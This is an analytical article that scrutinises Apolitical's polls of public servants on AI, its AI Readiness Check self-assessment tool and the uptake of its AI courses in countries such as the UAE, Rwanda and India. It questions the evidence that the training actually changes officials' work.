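Giesecke's 23% for heads of organisations is close to Scott's range for leaders, and the two surveys' figures differ mainly for everyone else. If Apolitical's overall figure is too high because keen users are more likely to answer its polls, that could largely explain the apparent gap between leaders and staff. The advice to leaders may still be good, since even 23% is low for people who decide on AI policy.

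In Apolitical's June 2024 survey, 64% of respondents were optimistic about the future use of AI in government. PublicTechnology's *Two thirds of officials expect AI to benefit government* (2025) reports a similar result from a YouGov poll of British officials in middle and senior grades, 65% of whom expected the government's AI plans to have a positive effect. YouGov polled only 101 people, so the margin of error is about 9 points, not counting any bias in who took part.

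Other results are less optimistic. In the Hoover survey, 41% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own job, 16% expected a negative one, and most of the rest expected no effect or didn't know. More than three-quarters of AI users were positive, so a network full of users would probably be optimistic too. People may also think that AI will be good for government but bad for them personally.

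In Public First's survey, the share of public servants who felt optimistic about AI also varied by country, from 33% in France to 95% in Saudi Arabia, with Britain at 43%. A global figure therefore depends heavily on where the respondents live, and Apolitical doesn't break down its 64% by country.

### What officials ask for

In January 2025 Apolitical asked 625 members what they needed to feel more confident and informed about using AI:

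- Training on how to use AI and its limitations: 39%
- Guidelines on responsible and safe use: 29%
- Time and encouragement to experiment: 14%
- Visible use of AI by leaders: 11%
- Better data: 4%
- Other: 2%

Members of a training platform were likely to choose training. The list also lacks an obvious option, access to a good, approved tool, and a course on Copilot won't help civil servants much if their department hasn't bought it. The Fabian Society, in the report that Markson describes, called civil servants' access to the best personal tools "frustratingly ad hoc", and one respondent complained that their department didn't accept a tool that other departments had licensed.

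Apolitical's annual reports on government work also show demand for support. *What's top of mind for public servants in 2025* (2025) lists "AI uncertainty" among its main findings: AI could help with repetitive daily tasks, but public servants lack training and guidance in using it. A year later, Dunton reports, Apolitical concluded that the debate had moved from whether AI belongs in government to how it will change the work.

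In its summary of the 2026 report, Apolitical says training is "still" the top request. But the summary's figures match those of the January 2025 poll, so they aren't good evidence that demand stayed the same for another year.

Apolitical's summaries can be imprecise in other ways. The 2025 Campus report says that three-quarters of public servants didn't think their government was keeping pace with citizens' needs, and suggests that AI could change this. Apolitical reached that figure by adding the 64% who disagreed that their government was moving fast enough to the 12% who weren't sure, in a poll with 128 answers.

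The 2026 report also covers what respondents think matters most for career progression in public service. According to Dunton, 35% chose leadership and people skills, 21% strategic thinking, 19% communication and only 12% "digital, data and AI confidence". Apolitical's respondents probably include a disproportionate number of AI enthusiasts, so a low score for AI skills is easier to believe than a high one would have been.

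## The AI Readiness Check and the use made of Apolitical's material

Apolitical's AI Readiness Check relies on volunteers, as its polls do, but its questions depend on the respondent's job. Leaders answer mostly for their organisations, while Implementers and Users answer mostly for themselves. Apolitical presents the results as showing how well governments are prepared for AI. A few public bodies have used the tool or the courses that go with it.

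### Twenty questions in six minutes

Each role has its own set of 20 yes-or-no questions, according to Apolitical's *How ARC can help your work in government*. A six-minute check allows about 18 seconds per question. Apolitical tells people who feel "in the middle" to choose the closer answer by instinct. The tool then recommends resources to address their gaps, and they can retake it later to measure their progress.

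The published results indicate the kinds of questions asked. Leaders say whether their organisation is running AI pilots or plans to within a year, and whether it has a plan for buying AI systems. Implementers say whether they have a learning plan and whether they know any frameworks for ethical AI. Thian's *Apolitical develops AI self-assessment tool for public officers in diverse roles* lists the four areas covered: ethical use, innovation, applications in operations and decisions, and workforce readiness.

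Apolitical took the competencies from existing frameworks, including those of UNESCO, the Alan Turing Institute and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It adapted the three roles from a framework for health workers in England. The questions run from basic to advanced abilities, following Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers often use to rank learning goals by difficulty.

The sources are respectable, but the yes-or-no format loses a lot of information. A Leader who doesn't know whether a procurement plan exists still has to pick an answer. Someone whose skills improve from poor to fair may answer "no" both times, so the tool will record no progress.

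The World Bank's *The Digital Competency Framework for the Public Administration* (2026) compares ways of assessing digital skills. It rates self-assessment as cheap, easy to use across a whole government and good for a first look at training needs. It also warns that people overestimate or underestimate their own skills, that vague descriptions make their answers less valid, and that other evidence has to support those answers. The training platform it recommends would combine a self-assessment of 10 to 15 minutes with knowledge tests and, for some roles, practical tasks.

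Apolitical's tool has the advantage of anonymity here. The World Bank argues that people assess themselves more accurately when the results can't affect their appraisals. Six minutes of yes-or-no questions, answered honestly, may well be enough for an official who wants to know what to learn next.

### What Leaders and Implementers answered

Apolitical (2025) published its main early results in July 2025, using checks completed by 16 June. In January 2026 Apolitical (2026) released a briefing based on nearly 5,000 checks from the previous year.

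| Role | Answered yes to | June 2025 | January 2026 briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Organisation runs AI pilots or plans to within a year | 72% | 70% |
| Leaders | Organisation plans to scale up its current pilots | 51% | – |
| Leaders | Organisation has an AI adoption strategy | 49% | – |
| Leaders | Organisation has a plan to procure AI | – | 41% |
| Leaders | Organisation is making its data ready for AI | – | 36% |
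| Implementers | Experiment with AI | 92% | – |
| Implementers | Have a learning plan | 37% | – |
| Implementers | Know frameworks for ethical AI | 32% | 26% |

The June figures for Leaders come from 435 people. Apolitical described the 72% as "nearly two-thirds" in the text of its 2025 report, although a chart on the same page shows the correct number.

Apolitical concludes that many governments are stuck at the pilot stage. The results are consistent with that but don't establish it. The 72% includes organisations that had only planned a pilot, and Apolitical doesn't say how long the other pilots had been running. An organisation in the third month of a trial has good reason not to have a plan for expansion, since it doesn't yet know whether the tool works. The figure on data is more worrying, because an organisation that wants to use AI with its own records has to put them in order first,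 whichever product it buys.

Leaders also describe their own organisations, and nobody has checked their answers. Two Leaders from the same ministry count twice and may disagree, so 72% of Leaders is not the same as 72% of organisations. An organisation that has done nothing about AI may have nobody who counts as a Leader, and it is then missing from the results. This probably makes governments look more advanced than they are.

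The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, which draws on official data from national governments, reports that nearly all OECD member countries have a strategy for AI in government, whereas only about half of Apolitical's Leaders said their organisation had one. Both can be true, because a national strategy doesn't give every agency its own plan. The OECD also finds that 32 of 36 countries have AI training for government but only 13 offer training on using AI in public services, and that funding for AI has outpaced readiness to procure it. The training and funding findings give some independent support to Apolitical's view that ambition exceeds preparation.

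The results for Implementers are harder to interpret. Implementers design and deliver AI projects, so it is unsurprising that 92% of them experiment with AI. The low figure for ethical frameworks is more informative, since people seldom understate what they know about their own job. But some may follow their department's rules on privacy and bias every day without thinking of them as a "framework for ethical AI".

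The briefing also reports that 76% of public servants use generative AI. This is lower than the 82% in Apolitical's July 2025 poll, but the difference may not reflect a fall in use, because the two figures come from different instruments and different groups of volunteers. The 76% is close to the 74% found in Public First's survey of ten countries late in 2025. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) adds that the public servants in that survey remained sceptical about how effectively their governments were deploying AI.

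### Five thousand answers, or eight thousand

Use of the AI Readiness Check grew quickly at first. When Apolitical (2025) announced the tool on 12 March 2025, more than 1,000 people had taken it. By June the total was over 4,000, from more than 100 countries.

The later figures are hard to reconcile. In February 2026 Apolitical (2026) described the year's data as coming from 5,000 public servants in 26 countries, without accounting for the other 75 or more countries. The same month Entarabi's *Apolitical Launches New Tools and Resources to Empower Government Employees* (2026) put the total since the launch at more than 8,000. If both totals were complete, about 3,000 people took the check in roughly five weeks. By 19 May the total was just under 9,000, so fewer than 1,000 more people had taken the check in the following three and a half months.

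The fall from 32% to 26% in familiarity with ethical frameworks is also odd. If the 4,000 early checks were all among the 5,000 in the briefing, and Implementers made up a constant share, only about 2% of the Implementers in the last 1,000 checks would have been familiar with an ethical framework, which is hard to believe.

Apolitical may have had around 8,000 checks by the end of 2025 and analysed only those from countries with enough answers, leaving 5,000 from 26 countries. This would explain all three oddities, but it is a guess that Apolitical could confirm or correct by explaining its method. Until it does, the change from 32% to 26% is not reliable evidence of a decline.

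The number of checks may also exceed the number of people who took them. Apolitical encourages users to repeat the assessment, which is anonymous, so the company may not be able to tell a returning user from a new one.

Apolitical calls this the largest global dataset on government AI capabilities, though some national datasets are bigger. For example, IPA's *AI Readiness Index in the Public Administration, Bulgaria* covers 6,254 civil servants surveyed in 2025. Apolitical's 5,000 answers average about 190 per country. If Leaders made up roughly one in nine respondents, as they did in June, the average country had about 20, too few to compare one government's leaders with another's.

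### Romania, the Philippines and other users

The best-documented use of the tool is in Romania, where the World Bank and the European Commission helped the government define the digital skills that its civil servants need. Apolitical's 2025 report says the World Bank was using the tool's "competency statements" for this work. The World Bank's own account, from January 2026, describes a smaller role for the tool. The Bank's team reviewed a range of existing frameworks and used Apolitical's check to confirm that basic AI skills belonged in Romania's new framework, particularly awareness of ethics and risk among non-technical staff.

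AI literacy is one of the Romanian framework's 22 competencies, which are grouped into seven areas. Most of the framework's structure comes from DigComp, the EU's general framework for digital skills. The team also examined 2,380 job descriptions and tested the framework in three institutions. Apolitical's contribution was therefore small. The World Bank also reviewed the UNESCO framework that Apolitical had used to build its questions, so some agreement between the Romanian framework and those questions was to be expected and isn't fully independent confirmation.

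Daniel Rosero's team at the Development Academy of the Philippines, which trains public servants, used the check to assess itself. Rosero told Apolitical that the team needed to strengthen its own abilities before it could support others. Starting a conversation among colleagues is a sensible use of a quick self-assessment, but Apolitical doesn't report which gaps the team found or what it did about them. Ukraine's training programme for chief digital transformation officers includes the tool among its materials. The Western Cape government in South Africa was still "exploring" wider use in July 2025.

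Governments have taken up the courses on a much larger scale. The United Arab Emirates made the introductory course compulsory for its more than 54,000 federal employees. Two months after it appeared on the government's training platform, 50.5% of those enrolled had finished it, which would be about 27,000 people if everyone had enrolled. Because the course was compulsory, the completion rate mostly reflects how fast the government enforced its rule, although Apolitical calls the result striking.

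Rwanda required the same course for its entire public service. According to Apolitical, nearly 200,000 people there have completed it, at least 76% of them frontline workers. In India, 100,000 civil servants have taken it on the national training platform. Brazil's school of public administration planned to put several of the courses, adapted and translated into Portuguese, on a platform open to the whole public sector. These governments could have chosen other trainers, and their substantial commitments are better evidence of demand than any of Apolitical's polls.

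Official documents appear to cite Apolitical's material rarely, and the clearest example is a citation by the World Bank. An Australian policy library catalogues Apolitical's report on the check and its annual surveys, which makes them easier to find but doesn't show that anyone has relied on them. The trade press has been quicker to use the material than governments or international bodies have.

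### Visitors, learners and people trained

When Apolitical launched the check, the Campus had trained 13,000 public servants, according to Thian. By July 2025 the headline number was 100,000, but according to a footnote in the 2025 report, this includes everyone who visited the site and opened Campus tools or content. The number who had enrolled in a course was 62,000, and Apolitical doesn't say how many of them finished.

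The UAE mandate could account for most of the growth in learners. The 13,000 people trained earlier and the UAE's 54,000 employees add up to 67,000, which is close to the reported total. However, Apolitical doesn't say whether that total includes people on the UAE's own platform.

CIO Africa repeated the number without its footnote, reporting that the Campus had "trained over 100,000 civil servants" in practical, ethical and leadership skills, although the figure counted visitors. In February, Entarabi similarly presented Apolitical's target of training one million people by the end of 2026 as nearly met, writing that the Campus already "supports nearly one million government employees". Apolitical announced three months later that it had reached half a million.

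The May 2026 announcement of 500,000 "trained" doesn't define the word, but its national figures help clarify it. Rwanda and India together account for almost 300,000, or nearly 60%, and adding the UAE's whole federal workforce raises the share to about 70%. All three governments used the same introductory course, which Apolitical describes as "awareness-level", so most of the half million probably learned what AI is, what it can do and what its main risks are. This is useful, especially for people who had never used AI, but running an AI project requires much more.

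It is also unclear how many of them finished. Apolitical says that people in Rwanda "completed" the course and that people in India have "taken" it. According to Apolitical's summary, its 2026 report on government work lists only 62,000 course enrolments. This is the same number as in July 2025, so it may be out of date, or it may cover only Apolitical's own platform, with everyone else learning through their governments.

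### Does the training change anyone's work?

Apolitical's evidence that the courses work is mainly feedback from learners. In May 2026 it reported that 75% of public servants on the Campus felt more confident using AI tools, 84% agreed that the Campus had made them more effective at their jobs, and 87% found the training relevant to their daily work. The last two figures each come from more than 10,000 responses, but that is only about 2% of the 500,000 people trained, and satisfied learners may be more likely to answer.

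Confidence is useful if people avoid AI because they find it intimidating, but it is weak evidence that they use it well. Learners who become more confident without getting better at spotting errors may do more harm than before. The 84% figure is more relevant because it concerns effectiveness, but people are poor judges of their own effectiveness. If Apolitical asks them as they finish the course, they have also had little time to find out whether it made them more effective.

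Scott argued in the same announcement that confidence goes with more use of AI, and that more responsible use means better services. The data, from more than 4,500 responses, support only the link between confidence and use. People could also grow confident because they use AI often, and more use isn't necessarily more responsible use.

The personal stories in the 2025 report have similar limits. Edward Kipkalya, who works for a leadership foundation in Kenya, took a Campus course and then held sessions for young public servants, many of whom feared that AI would take their jobs. The headline quotes Kipkalya as saying that "at least half" of them changed their perspective, but the text gives the figure as 40%. Either would be an achievement for a few sessions, but neither describes a change in anyone's work. In Belgium, Iason Foscolos encouraged colleagues to use the Campus's resources and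 found that they began suggesting ideas, such as a single search bar for federal services. That is an early sign of a practical effect, though the search bar was still only under discussion.

InnovateUS, an American training programme that Google.org also funds, has asked more directly what training achieves. The GovLab explains that InnovateUS set up a research project, the Observatory of Public Sector AI, to find out which kinds of training lead to better services. The first report came out in October 2026. In Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu present the results on confidence after training as encouraging. They treat the effect on everyday work and on residents as an open question, and ask whether an AI tool changes how a caseworker or a budget analyst does the job.

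Apolitical's announcements would be more convincing if they made the same distinction, though InnovateUS doesn't always make it either. Rainie and Porumbescu write that early evidence suggests the programme is "already succeeding" in closing the learning gap, and support this with the numbers trained in Washington, DC, Indiana and Ohio. Their headline also gives 250,000 as the number of public servants trained "on AI", but the total in the text includes people who took courses in human-centred design and data analysis.

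Their best example of a benefit comes from Pennsylvania, where 175 state employees who learned to use ChatGPT responsibly reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. The employees estimated the saving themselves, and it reflects the tool as well as the training, so it can't show how much the training added. *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (McCue, 2026) leaves out the qualification about days of use and attributes the estimate to the state.

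A child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, with no AI training, used ChatGPT to help draft a court report. The worker entered confidential details about the family and didn't notice that the chatbot had played down signs of danger to the child. A good course should make both mistakes less common. A survey about confidence wouldn't show whether a course had done so, but a practical test could. Trainers could give officials a draft containing planted errors and some confidential material, and see which errors they catch and what they paste into a chatbot.

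Governments that make a course compulsory are unusually well placed to run such a test, because their learners include people who wouldn't have volunteered. A ministry could choose at random which offices take the course first, then give the same task to staff in those offices and in the ones still waiting. If the trained staff did no better, the ministry would find out before sending everyone else on the course.
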